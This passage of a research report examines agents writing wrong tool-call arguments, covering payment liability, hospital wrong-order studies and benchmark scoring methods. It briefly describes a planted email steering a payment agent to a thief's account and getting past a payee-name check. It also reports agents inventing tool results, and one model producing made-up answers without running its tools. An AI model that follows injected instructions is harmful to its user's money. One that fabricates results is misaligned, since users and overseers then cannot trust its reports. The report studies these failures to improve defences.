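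The law is less settled than the banks' terms suggest. In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, but it isn't clear whether a transfer counts as unauthorised when the customer gave an agent general permission to handle money. Eliaszadeh, a lawyer quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money*, says a court might treat a prompt injection like the theft of a customer's login details, which would make the payment unauthorised. Or it might decide that customers who give an agent their credentials have authorised what it does with them. No regulator or court had settled the question when she spoke.

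On the first view, the user whose agent paid the thief's account instead of Daniel's might get her money back. The user whose agent sent Daniel $300 instead of $30 would find that harder, because nobody stole anything and she gave the agent access. Accidental errors could therefore leave customers less protected than attacks do, although this is an inference from Eliaszadeh's remarks, not a court ruling.

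Credit cards follow different rules. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This broad standard arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. So if an agent orders ten printers instead of one, the customer may be better off having paid by card than by bank transfer.

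The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, treats AI systems as products and makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm. It doesn't cover money lost solely through a payment error (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Britain has no liability regime specific to AI, and its strict product liability generally doesn't extend to AI services. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), from the British law firm Ashfords, argues that companies need a better definition of consent before agents make payments on a large scale, because customers will set general goals instead of approving each transaction.

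Whatever the rule, somebody has to establish what the user asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, describes how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The user in the Daniel example would need to have kept her conversation with the agent to show that she had asked for $30 and not $300.

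## Error rates and tested checks for wrong patients, doses and bank accounts

The best-measured human error that resembles a wrong-argument call is a medical order for the wrong patient. A doctor orders the right drug, scan or blood test but enters it in another patient's record, and the hospital's software accepts the order because every value in it is valid. Researchers have counted these errors across tens of millions of orders and tested several ways to prevent them. They know less about wrong doses and misdirected bank transfers.

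### Counting wrong-patient orders

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report such errors. In one collection, 120 US institutions voluntarily reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders each over seven months, according to *Measure Worksheet 2723*, a review by the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of healthcare quality. But Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, estimated that clinicians at just four hospitals placed 5,246 such orders in 2009.

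Researchers found wrong-patient orders with the retract-and-reorder measure, which searches a hospital's records for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, withdraws it within 10 minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In these cases, the first order was most likely an error.

To test this, researchers phoned clinicians soon after the search flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Other hospitals have confirmed up to 81% of flagged events, though Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, cite one study that confirmed only 67%. Many of the false alarms came from specialist ward rounds, such as those for patients fed through a vein, where clinicians often cancel orders quickly for other reasons.

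The 2009 estimate is 0.58 wrong-patient orders per 1,000. Columbia University's *Our Impact* adds that one clinician in six placed an order for the wrong patient that year, and one inpatient in 37 had an order placed for them that was meant for another patient.

The same method can find other wrong values. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) applied it to a large US health system's orders for 2018. They call an order "wrong parameter" if a clinician withdraws it and then places it again for the same patient with one element changed, such as the dose. This is very close to a wrong-argument call. Of 5.5 million medication orders, 81,506 fitted the wrong-parameter pattern, about 14 times the 5,764 that looked like wrong-patient orders.

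| Error | Where | Per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Four hospitals, 2009 (Adelman and colleagues) | 0.58 |
| | General studies (Garrod and colleagues) | 0.32–0.61 |
| | Emergency departments (Garrod and colleagues) | 1.42–2.02 |
| | One intensive care study (Garrod and colleagues) | 0.28 |
| Wrong dose | Medication orders, 2018 (Spector and colleagues) | 3.7 |
| Wrong frequency | Medication orders, 2018 (Spector and colleagues) | 2.3 |
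| Wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection | Medication orders, 2018 (Spector and colleagues) | 1.0 |

The last three rows are calculated from counts of flagged orders, some of which were correct. A doctor may change a dose because a test result has just arrived, or because the pharmacy stocks a different tablet. In a preliminary check of the wrong-frequency measure, 130 of 151 flagged events (86%) were real errors. The size of a change helps to distinguish errors from legitimate changes. Spector and colleagues point out that changing an insulin dose from 29 units to 30 may not indicate an error, while changing it from 3 to 30 probably corrects one.

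All these figures leave out many errors because the measure counts an error only if the clinician who made it quickly corrected it. It misses errors that a pharmacist catches, that the clinician notices an hour later, or that result in the patient getting the drug. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the erroneous medication orders. One of the National Quality Forum's reviewers objected that the link between self-corrected errors and actual harm was unclear. Spector and colleagues answer that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often, which gives researchers enough events for a trial.

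That makes the measure practical but can also make it misleading. If a remedy helped clinicians notice errors just after placing an order, the number of retract-and-reorder events would rise even though patients would be safer. The measure is more reliable for remedies that act before the order.

### Interruptions and a remedy that failed

When researchers interviewed clinicians right after wrong-patient orders, they found that 80.6% of the errors had followed an interruption. Typically, a clinician opens a second patient's record to deal with someone's question, then resumes the first patient's order without reopening that patient's record. Only 10.6% of the errors came from clicking the neighbouring name in a list, which was the explanation given in early surveys and is similar to Norman's description errors.

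In a randomised trial covering 12.1 million orders by 3,356 clinicians, those who could open only one patient record at a time placed just as many wrong-patient orders as those who could open four. US guidance had recommended the one-record limit in 2016. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the revised guidance drops the limit because it did not work and had led clinicians to borrow colleagues' logins or give orders verbally.

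### Clicking or retyping

Adelman and colleagues tested two other checks in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, from December 2010 to June 2011. When clinicians in one group opened the order screen, an alert showed the patient's name, sex and age, and they had to click once to confirm. Clinicians in the second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. A control group had neither check.

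The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports 35% fewer near misses in a later eight-week pilot of retyping in an emergency department. It compares this with a study by Green and colleagues, in which clinicians couldn't close an alert for 2.5 seconds and errors fell by 30% in the short term.

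Retyping added 6.6 seconds per session in the trial and 6.2 in the pilot, although clinicians who knew the system well took only 4.0, according to Lombardi and colleagues. In one Boston emergency department, about 4.7 sessions in every 1,000 contained a wrong-patient order that the clinician then corrected. If retyping prevented 40% of these, clinicians there would spend about an hour retyping for each near miss avoided. That time may be worth spending on orders for dangerous drugs, but it is harder to justify for routine blood tests.

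Retyping a patient's initials and age may prevent more errors than clicking to confirm because it is harder to do without thinking about who the patient is. At 0.58 errors per 1,000 orders, a hospital that checked every order would ask clinicians to confirm about 1,700 correct orders for each wrong one, and they can click yes without reading. But the trial can't separate the effect of typing from that of the extra seconds it takes, and the study by Green and colleagues suggests that a pause alone might prevent some of the errors.

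Gould, Cox and colleagues tested pauses in *Now Check Your Input* (2016). In a laboratory data-entry task, people were more likely to check their entries if the program made them wait briefly before confirming, and longer waits led to more checking. When the researchers repeated the experiment with online workers, longer waits led the workers to switch to other tasks, which made the waits less effective. So a pause has to be long enough for people to look at the values but short enough that they don't switch tasks.

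### Photographs and distinct names

A photograph in the patient's record doesn't slow anyone down. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analysed 2,558,746 orders placed over two years in the Boston emergency department, where staff photographed some patients on arrival and the picture appeared at the top of the record.

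Clinicians placed 1.86 wrong-patient orders per 1,000 orders without a patient photograph and 1.33 with one. After adjustment for differences in patients, clinicians and shifts, a photograph was associated with 43% lower odds of an error (39% to 48%). Across all 27.6 million orders in the hospital, the reduction was 23%.

This was a cohort study, so nobody assigned the photographs at random. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with them, which would have hidden some of the photographs' benefit. Other differences that the researchers didn't measure could have exaggerated it.

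Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found much the same in three US children's hospitals. Across 3.4 million ordering sessions, the odds of an error were 40% lower (25% to 52%) for patients with photographs. The overall error rate also fell from 0.32 to 0.24 per 1,000 sessions after all three hospitals had started taking photographs. But the hospitals didn't photograph babies under six months, who are probably the hardest patients to tell apart, and Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have a picture.

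Two large observational studies that agree are decent evidence, though the same confounding could affect both. Montefiore Einstein, a medical centre in New York, describes a randomised trial across several hospitals that compares order alerts with and without photographs. The revised US guidance already rates photographs as strongly supported, based on the two observational studies and a simulation in which people noticed wrong-patient errors sooner when the record had a photograph.

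The likely reason is that clinicians recognize the face of a patient they have just examined. Surnames can look alike in a list, and a clinician who opened the wrong record by accident may not read the name at all. But Rzewnicki and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians looked at the photographs.

A hospital can also make the names in its records more distinct. Newborns often appear under names such as Babygirl Jackson or Babygirl Johnson. One 50-bed neonatal unit began to include the mother's first name, so those two babies became Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson. Columbia University reports that the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%, based on comparing the unit before and after the change, with no control group. Since 2019, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns.

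### Decimal points and dose limits

Photographs can't help with a wrong number. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, describe a patient who should have received a drug at 6.8 millilitres an hour. The infusion pump, which feeds fluid into a vein at a set rate, ran at 68, and the patient died the next day. Investigators found that the decimal point key needed a harder press than the digits, so a nurse could easily think the pump had registered the decimal point when it hadn't.

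Thimbleby and Cairns call this an "out by 10" error. If *i* is the intended number and *a* is the number the machine acts on, the error is out by 10 when *a*/*i* or *i*/*a* is at least 10, as in paying Daniel $300 instead of $30.

Thimbleby and Cairns propose that devices refuse malformed numbers, which many currently accept. One common pump, the Graseby 3400, reads 1.2.3 as 1.3 without any warning. In simulations of typing with random slips, they found that blocking malformed numbers would prevent between a third and just over half of out-by-10 errors, depending on which keys people hit by accident. No people took part, so the real benefit is uncertain. The check would not have stopped the fatal entry of 68, because 68 is a well-formed number.

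To catch that, many pumps carry a library of drugs with dose limits for each. A hard limit blocks the dose, while a soft limit gives a warning that the user can override. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) covers a year of logs from 2,044 pumps in a hospital in Riyadh. Users cancelled 10,017 wrong drugs and 8,533 wrong doses, or about 8 wrong doses for every 1,000 infusions started from the library. On average, they took about 27 seconds to correct either kind of error.

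Some of the researchers worked for the pump's manufacturer. The researchers couldn't use the logs to identify a wrong dose if it was within the limits and nobody cancelled it. Users also started about a quarter of all infusions without the drug library, so its limits didn't apply.

A more basic weakness of limits is that the pump has no information about who the patient is or what the doctor ordered. It can reject a dose that nobody should get, but not one that is wrong only for this patient. Waterson and colleagues cite a widely accepted estimate that this kind of software can prevent only 28% of errors with intravenous drugs, although they think the estimate may be too low.

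### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Soft limits also depend on people reading the warnings. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a $444 billion order, more than 7,000 times the intended value.

According to notices published in 2024 by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, a pop-up then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode it. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million and criticised it for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

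The trader entered the right number, 58,000,000, in the wrong field. Both fields accepted whole numbers, so a format check would have passed it, and on rereading the digits the trader would have seen the ones they expected. A single warning that read "You are about to sell $444 billion of shares" would probably have been more useful than 711 separate warnings.

### Account numbers and names

Thimbleby and Cairns (2017), in *Interactive numerals*, call account numbers quasi-numerals because people type them like numbers but they work like names. Doubling one makes no sense, and a limit can't flag one as too large because its size has no meaning.

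Many account numbers contain a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits. If somebody mistypes one digit, the calculation usually gives a different result and the bank's software can reject the number. But this only tests whether the number could belong to a real account, not whose account it is.

*The $100,000 Keying Error* (2008), by the computer scientist Kai Olsen, describes how Grete Fossbakk, a Norwegian bank customer, lost about $100,000 by mistyping an account number. She was sending 500,000 kroner to her daughter through her bank's website and typed 12 digits instead of the 11 in a Norwegian account number. The website dropped the last digit without telling her, which left a valid account number belonging to a stranger. She confirmed the payment, and the stranger gambled away much of the money.

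The bank could have prevented this by rejecting a 12-digit number. Fossbakk could also have prevented it by comparing the number on the confirmation page with her daughter's account number digit by digit. But the two numbers were nearly identical, and she had no reason to suspect that the website had changed what she typed. If the page had shown the account holder's name, she would only have had to notice that it wasn't her daughter's.

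UK banks now make this comparison through a service called Confirmation of Payee, which the largest ones introduced in 2020. The customer enters a name as well as an account number. Her bank checks them with the recipient's bank and tells her whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. She can still go ahead after a warning. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

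This works because the name and the number both identify the same person, so a slip in one makes them disagree. If Fossbakk's typing error leads to a random account, the holder's name will almost certainly differ from her daughter's. A person who rereads the number, or software that recalculates its check digit, has only the same 11 digits and no second description to compare them with.

The two descriptions have to come from different sources. Suppose each of two checks misses one error in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one error in a hundred. If both rely on the same faulty record, the second check will miss the same error as the first.

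Waterson and colleagues cite a simulation in which the patient's wristband didn't match the doctor's order. Nurses corrected the error 46% of the time with a traditional pump, 58% with a pump that had dose limits, and 88% with a pump that made them scan a barcode to verify the patient's identity. The barcode pump wasn't connected to the hospital's records, so the nurses caught the error themselves by comparing the screen with the wristband. However, Weatherford and colleagues warn that staff on real wards sometimes scan a spare copy of the wristband away from the bed. The scan then succeeds even if the wrong patient is in the bed.

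### Which findings carry over to agents

Redundancy is the most promising of these ideas for agents because it doesn't depend on how people or language models think, but it wouldn't catch every error. In the Daniel example, a name check would probably stop the payment to the thief, whose account is unlikely to be in the name of Daniel Reyes. It would allow the $300 payment, which goes to the right person, and the payment to Daniel Reed, whose name matches his account number.

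A careful thief could also get past the check. If the planted email says Daniel's payments now go through a company and gives the company's name and account number, the agent may copy both, and the bank will report a match. The name therefore has to come from the user or her address book.

Limits should transfer too, but a limit high enough to cover the user's rent would also allow the $300 payment. Citigroup's error suggests a more useful check for agents that trade or shop, in which software calculates an order's total value before it runs and compares that with the amount the user mentioned.

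The result for retyping is harder to apply. An agent that has to rewrite its call may repeat the error. A payment app could ask the user to type the amount or the payee's surname instead of tapping "approve". But the clinicians in the trial were about to write their own orders, while the user would be reviewing a call the agent had already written, and might copy the number from the screen without checking it.

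Distinct names take little effort to try. An address book could list "Daniel Reyes (flatmate)" and "Daniel Reed (plumber)", and a developer could avoid having both `reports_old` and `old_reports`. This should help the person who reads the call. The neonatal study doesn't show whether it would help a language model choose correctly, but that would be easy to test.

Developers could also use the retract-and-reorder measure by searching their logs for cases where a user cancels or reverses an agent's action and soon afterwards has it repeated with one value changed. As in the hospitals, they would have to ask some of those users what had happened, because people also change their minds. The search would miss every wrong payment that nobody noticed.

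All of this requires logs that show where an error arose. Thimbleby and Cairns complain that infusion pumps record the number they acted on but not the keys the nurse pressed, so investigators often can't tell whether the person or the machine made the error. The drive deletions on Windows raise the same problem, because the path can change after the agent writes it. An agent's log should therefore keep the user's words, the call as the model wrote it, and the command that finally ran.

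## How benchmarks score arguments and what they miss

To measure how often agents write wrong arguments, researchers need to know the right value in each case. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method for marking the results. Its designers choose the requests in advance, so they can record the right values for each one. A bank can't use the same methods to stop a real payment that has a wrong argument, because a request that a customer has just typed has no answer key.

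### Four ways to mark one payment

Suppose a task is "Pay Daniel the $30 I owe him". The agent calls `transfer_money` with the right account but an amount of 300, then tells the user, "I've paid Daniel." The table shows four ways a benchmark could mark this run. The gold call is the tool call that the benchmark records as correct, and the reference text is a short description such as "Payment to Daniel".

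| Method | What it compares | Verdict on the $300 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gold call | The agent's call and the gold call | Wrong, because 300 isn't 30 |
| Final state | The bank's database after the run and a correct version of it | Wrong, because Daniel has $270 too much |
| AI judge | The agent's answer and the reference text, and sometimes the call | Probably correct, unless the judge also receives the call |
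| Text matching | Words in the agent's answer and in the reference text | Correct, because both mention Daniel |

Comparing calls is a strict test, since it would fail an agent that sent Daniel two payments of $15 instead of one payment of $30. Comparing final bank balances would pass that agent because Daniel still receives $30. But comparing final states misses errors in calls that only look something up, because those calls don't change the database. If the user asks how much she paid Daniel in March and the agent searches May instead, she gets a wrong answer and the agent still passes.

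An AI judge is a language model that reads the result and gives a verdict. It can accept any reasonable wording, which makes it popular for open-ended tasks, but it can't check a value it never receives. Text matching takes less compute but has the same weakness.

### Gold calls in BFCL

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), is the standard example of the gold-call method. It compares syntax trees, which break a call into its function name and arguments. This method can easily scale to thousands of functions.

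BFCL's "simple" tasks test only whether the model fills in the arguments correctly, because they offer one tool and need one call (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026). The "multiple" tasks also test whether the model chooses the right tool from several.

Before comparing two calls, a scorer removes differences that don't matter. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, convert all values to lower case and strip punctuation. That is safe for names but could be risky for amounts, because 3.0 becomes 30 without its decimal point. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a checker that converts numbers to a standard form instead.

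In August 2026, Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, the current version. A model passed a task only if it made every required call with every argument right. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 84.8% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 84.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 72.2%. The margin of error was four to five points.

Not all of these failures are wrong arguments, since a missing call or a wrong tool also fails the task. Scores can also depend on the format in which a model has to write its calls. GPT-4o, a model from November 2024, scored 81.9%, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the newer model is probably not that much worse at filling in arguments. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its calls as Python code instead of in the usual JSON format, its score rose by over 10 points, to 82.8%.

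The overall score on the BFCL leaderboard is even less informative about arguments. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, 40% of the v4 score comes from agent tasks such as web search and memory, 30% from multi-turn conversations, and 10% from how models handle requests for which no tool is relevant. Single-turn calls, where argument errors are easiest to isolate, make up the remaining 20%.

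For longer tasks, a comparison at the end may not reveal where an error began. *Prefix Executability* (October 2026) proposes replaying a run one step at a time and scoring each step.

### Final states in τ-bench

τ-bench, from the company Sierra, is the standard example of the final-state method. The agent works in customer service, for instance rebooking flights, and another language model plays the customer. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. No AI judge decides whether the agent passed, according to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results.

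τ-bench also measures consistency, with a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or only 43%. This is useful for wrong arguments because an agent that usually pays the right person can still be too unreliable to handle money.

The current version is τ³-bench, released on 18 March 2026. According to Barres, who led the work on the previous version, it adds tasks that require searching a body of knowledge, adds tests of voice agents, and corrects older tasks. The voice tests produce a clear kind of wrong argument, a misheard name or email address. Sierra reports that voice agents fail most often while verifying the customer's identity, because once the agent mishears one of these details, everything after that fails too.

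Scores differ greatly between types of task. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 94.7% on telecom tasks, 76.7% on airline tasks, 69.9% on retail tasks, and 38.1% on the new banking tasks. Claude Fable 5 scores 80.2% on the airline tasks in the benchmark's previous version, according to ai-router.triadasite.ru, a comparison site whose methods are unclear. None of these scores measures only argument errors, because an agent can also fail by breaking the airline's rules or leaving a request unfinished.

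Princeton University warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent could get a perfect score on those tasks only by matching some wrong answers. Princeton now uses a cleaned set for its main results.

### From error types to error rates

A pass rate doesn't show what went wrong, so some researchers sort the failures into types. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defined seven types and tested models on 150 requests. In one request, the user wanted jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 called the right function but asked for jokes about the workplace. GPT-4 avoided incorrect argument values in 94% of its calls and GPT-3.5 in 86%. Those models are now outdated, but the categories are still in use.

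*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers only arguments and identifies five types of failure, of which "task deviation" is the closest to a wrong-argument call.

| What goes wrong | Kokane and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A value of the right form isn't what the user wanted | Incorrect argument value | Task deviation |
| A required value is missing | Incorrect argument value | Missing information |
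| The agent adds a value nobody asked for | – | Redundant information |
| The agent invents a parameter name | Incorrect argument name | Hallucination name |
| The type or format is wrong | Incorrect argument type, invalid format | Specification mismatch |
| The agent invents a function, makes too few calls or repeats one | Three separate types | – |

The older scheme puts missing and wrong values in one category, although a format check catches missing required values but not wrong ones. The newer scheme separates them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found more than sixty named categories. The same error can have a different name in each study, which makes it hard to add up their results.

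Xiong and colleagues also tested what causes each type. They started with 600 runs for each of four models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus, and altered the inputs in 15 ways. Removing one detail from the user's request had the largest effect. Between 42% and 59% of runs then contained a task deviation, while 3% to 10% had missing information, so the models usually filled the gap with a value of their own instead of leaving it empty.

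Not all of those deviations came from the missing detail. When the researchers changed only the style of the labels in a tool's results, which shouldn't matter, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini still deviated in about 20% of runs. The marking was also strict, since it compared each run with the original correct run, and a model had no way to recover some of the deleted details. In one case, though, the model worked out the language code "ja" after the researchers deleted it from "Japanese language (ja)".

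In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) compared errors in arguments with errors in tool choice. They gave a language model the descriptions of seven sets of tools, such as those for Slack and for the version-control program Git, and had it write realistic tasks and the tool calls needed to solve them. An AI judge then scored 391 of the resulting records, rating the tool choice perfect in 77% of them and the arguments perfect in only 42%.

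Values were the weakest part of the arguments in 223 records, compared with 44 for relevance, the next most common problem. A judge from a different company also found that values were the most common problem by a wide margin.

The gap between 77% and 42% probably overstates how much more often models get arguments wrong than tool names. The argument score averages six marks, so a single low mark prevents a perfect score. The records also contain calls that a model wrote for invented tasks, not calls by agents at work, and both judges were language models. Still, it makes sense that arguments would fail more often, because a call has one tool name but can have many arguments. Git's tools have an average of 11.2 parameters. If a model gets each value right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a call with 11 values will be entirely correct only 90% of the time.

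In Git, the `ref` parameter appears in seven tools, and its meaning varies among them. The records for Redis, a database program, often contain the right function, key and value but leave out an expiry time that the task implied. A benchmark that compared only function names would give those calls full marks.

### What one wrong value does to the result

Counting wrong arguments doesn't show how much they matter, because an agent might notice a strange result and try again. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how much they matter by introducing them deliberately.

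The agents worked with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Each agent did a task normally and then repeated it. In the repeat, after the agent wrote its first tool call, software replaced one important value with a wrong one that the tool would still accept. It might change London to Manchester, substitute another patient's number, or move a date by 180 days. The tool ran with the wrong value, and the agent received the result and carried on.

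Gurram marked the runs with a program called a validator, which uses no language model. It checks four things:

- whether the agent called the right tools
- whether those tools ran with the right values
- whether any changes to stored data were correct
- whether the facts in the agent's answer match what the right call would have returned

An answer to a question about London's weather fails if it gives Manchester's temperature, even if it is well written and mentions only London. The validator can check this because the simulated weather tool always returns the same result for the same arguments. Gurram tested this by replaying 10,396 logged results and reproduced all of them.

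The experiment produced 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash. The failure rate was 52.4% without the wrong value and 74.5% with it. Only the altered run failed in 286 pairs, and only the normal run failed in 47. The increase is therefore (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

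Agents often failed even without the wrong value, partly because they didn't receive the tools' schemas and had to guess the parameter names. When Gurram supplied the schemas in a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Many calls therefore failed before a wrong value could affect the result. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none was malformed, failures rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This is closer to the effect on an agent that writes valid calls, but the estimate is less rigorous because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run.

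In 157 of the 286 runs that failed only with the wrong value, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. Another 39 ended in a refusal. The validator counts a refusal as a failure, but for a payment, refusing would be much better than carrying on. The rest were mostly incomplete or contained invented results.

### Why the judges saw so little

Gurram also gave the same runs to a panel of three AI judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and took the majority verdict.

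| Marking method | Failed, normal runs | Failed, altered runs | Increase, all pairs | Increase, valid calls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points | 44.7 points |
| Panel of three AI judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 points | 9.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | 4.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The panel's 2.5-point difference across all pairs could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 5.6. The wrong values even seemed to help when scoring used text matching.

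The judges missed most of the effect because they had only the agent's answer and a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The reference describes the task but doesn't include the temperature, so a judge can't tell whether the agent reported the weather for the right city. When the altered call ran without an error, the wrong value itself appeared in only 22.1% of the answers, so the judges usually couldn't spot it there either.

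The panel also marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both sets of runs. If a judge has already failed the normal run, failing the altered one too adds nothing to the difference.

Human annotators wouldn't have solved this problem. Three annotators marked 100 of the altered runs using the same references, and all three agreed on 91. But in the 18 cases where their majority disagreed with the validator, the simulated tools' actual results supported the validator in 16 and were ambiguous in the other two. The annotators agreed with one another because they all had the same inadequate information.

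The AI judges in this experiment never received the calls or the tools' results. A judge given them might have caught many more errors, so these findings don't show that AI judges are useless for checking arguments.

### Wrong answer keys and unused tools

The gold calls in Gurram's benchmark were unreliable as well. Of 945 tasks that the validator could check, 360 (38%) had a gold call that contradicted the user's request. The software that created the tasks had often picked one set of random values for the request and another for the gold call. For example, the request might be for a three-day forecast and the gold call for a five-day one. Other gold calls ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock", or were just placeholders.

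An agent that did exactly what the user asked would fail such a task. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the requests. With the original gold calls, the models' accuracy on normal runs would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. This is a serious problem for anyone measuring wrong arguments, because the answer key contained the same kind of error.

A model can also look resistant to wrong arguments because it never uses its tools. Gemini-2.0-Flash didn't execute a single tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the software running it accepted the answer and ignored the call. The answer often contained a made-up result. The model failed 94.9% of its normal runs and 95.4% of its altered ones, so the wrong values seemed to have almost no effect, and an earlier analysis had counted it as rejecting 95% of them.

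Text matching scored Gemini-2.0-Flash at 63.4% on normal runs, while the validator scored it at 5.6%. An invented forecast for Mumbai can pass text matching because it still contains the word "Mumbai".

Some models avoid tools without making things up. In *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 99.2% of mathematics questions correctly while calling a tool in only 3.9% of cases, because it could solve most of them by itself. Its score is real but is almost no evidence of how well it fills in arguments. *TOOLMATH* reports the rate of tool calls alongside accuracy, which makes this easy to notice.

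### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

Gurram also tested a simple automatic monitor that withholds the agent's answer if the tools have returned two errors or if the answer contains a number that isn't in any tool result. The monitor takes about seven microseconds per run.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of 600 answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that drop came from withholding so many answers, since withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from picking the right answers to withhold.

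Those figures come from text matching. An AI judge's marks showed a similar small advantage, but both methods relied on reference texts that didn't contain the right answers. By the validator's marking, 100 of the 186 answers withheld on checkable tasks would have been wrong, compared with about 130 in a random selection of the same size. Some of that gap is ordinary variation between runs, but there is no evidence here that the monitor could tell good answers from bad ones.

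The rule about tool errors rarely catches wrong arguments, because it looks for calls that fail, and a call with a wrong but valid value succeeds. In a test on 374 altered runs, the rule flagged 3.2%, compared with 3.5% of normal runs of the same tasks, so it missed nearly 97% of the altered runs.

### How far to trust the experiment

Gurram has withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the paper, which relied on AI judges. These were that a wrong value had an effect of only 3.4 points, that an error had a probability of about 0.62 of carrying through to the answer, and that the monitor reduced invented results in every model that used tools. The 0.62 figure came from a flawed calculation, and the monitor helped mostly by withholding so many answers.

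The new version is more convincing because each altered run has a normal run to compare it with and the validator checks facts instead of impressions. But one researcher did the work, and wrote some of the marking rules while looking at the same data. Changing 20 of those rules one at a time never moved overall accuracy by more than 2.7 points, so the exact rules don't seem to matter much. The age of the models matters more, since all seven date from early 2025 or before, and a current model might be quicker to notice that it has the weather for the wrong city.

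The main limit is that the software changes the value after the agent has written it. The agent writes "London" and the software replaces it, so the agent can't catch the error by reviewing its own call, which was usually correct. It can only notice that the result looks wrong. This resembles the Windows bug in which a path changed between the agent and the disk, but not the case in which the agent itself writes 300 instead of 30. Noticing a strange result is enough for a weather forecast, which the agent can request again, but it comes too late for a deleted folder or a payment.

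### What a direct test needs

In a direct test, the agent would see a proposed call before it runs and judge whether it should go ahead. A guard or a person could take the same test.

Every altered call needs a matching correct one, with the same request, earlier tool results and arguments except for the value under test. Without the correct calls, a checker that objected to everything would get full marks. People should also verify that the "correct" calls are correct, because many gold calls in Gurram's benchmark were not.

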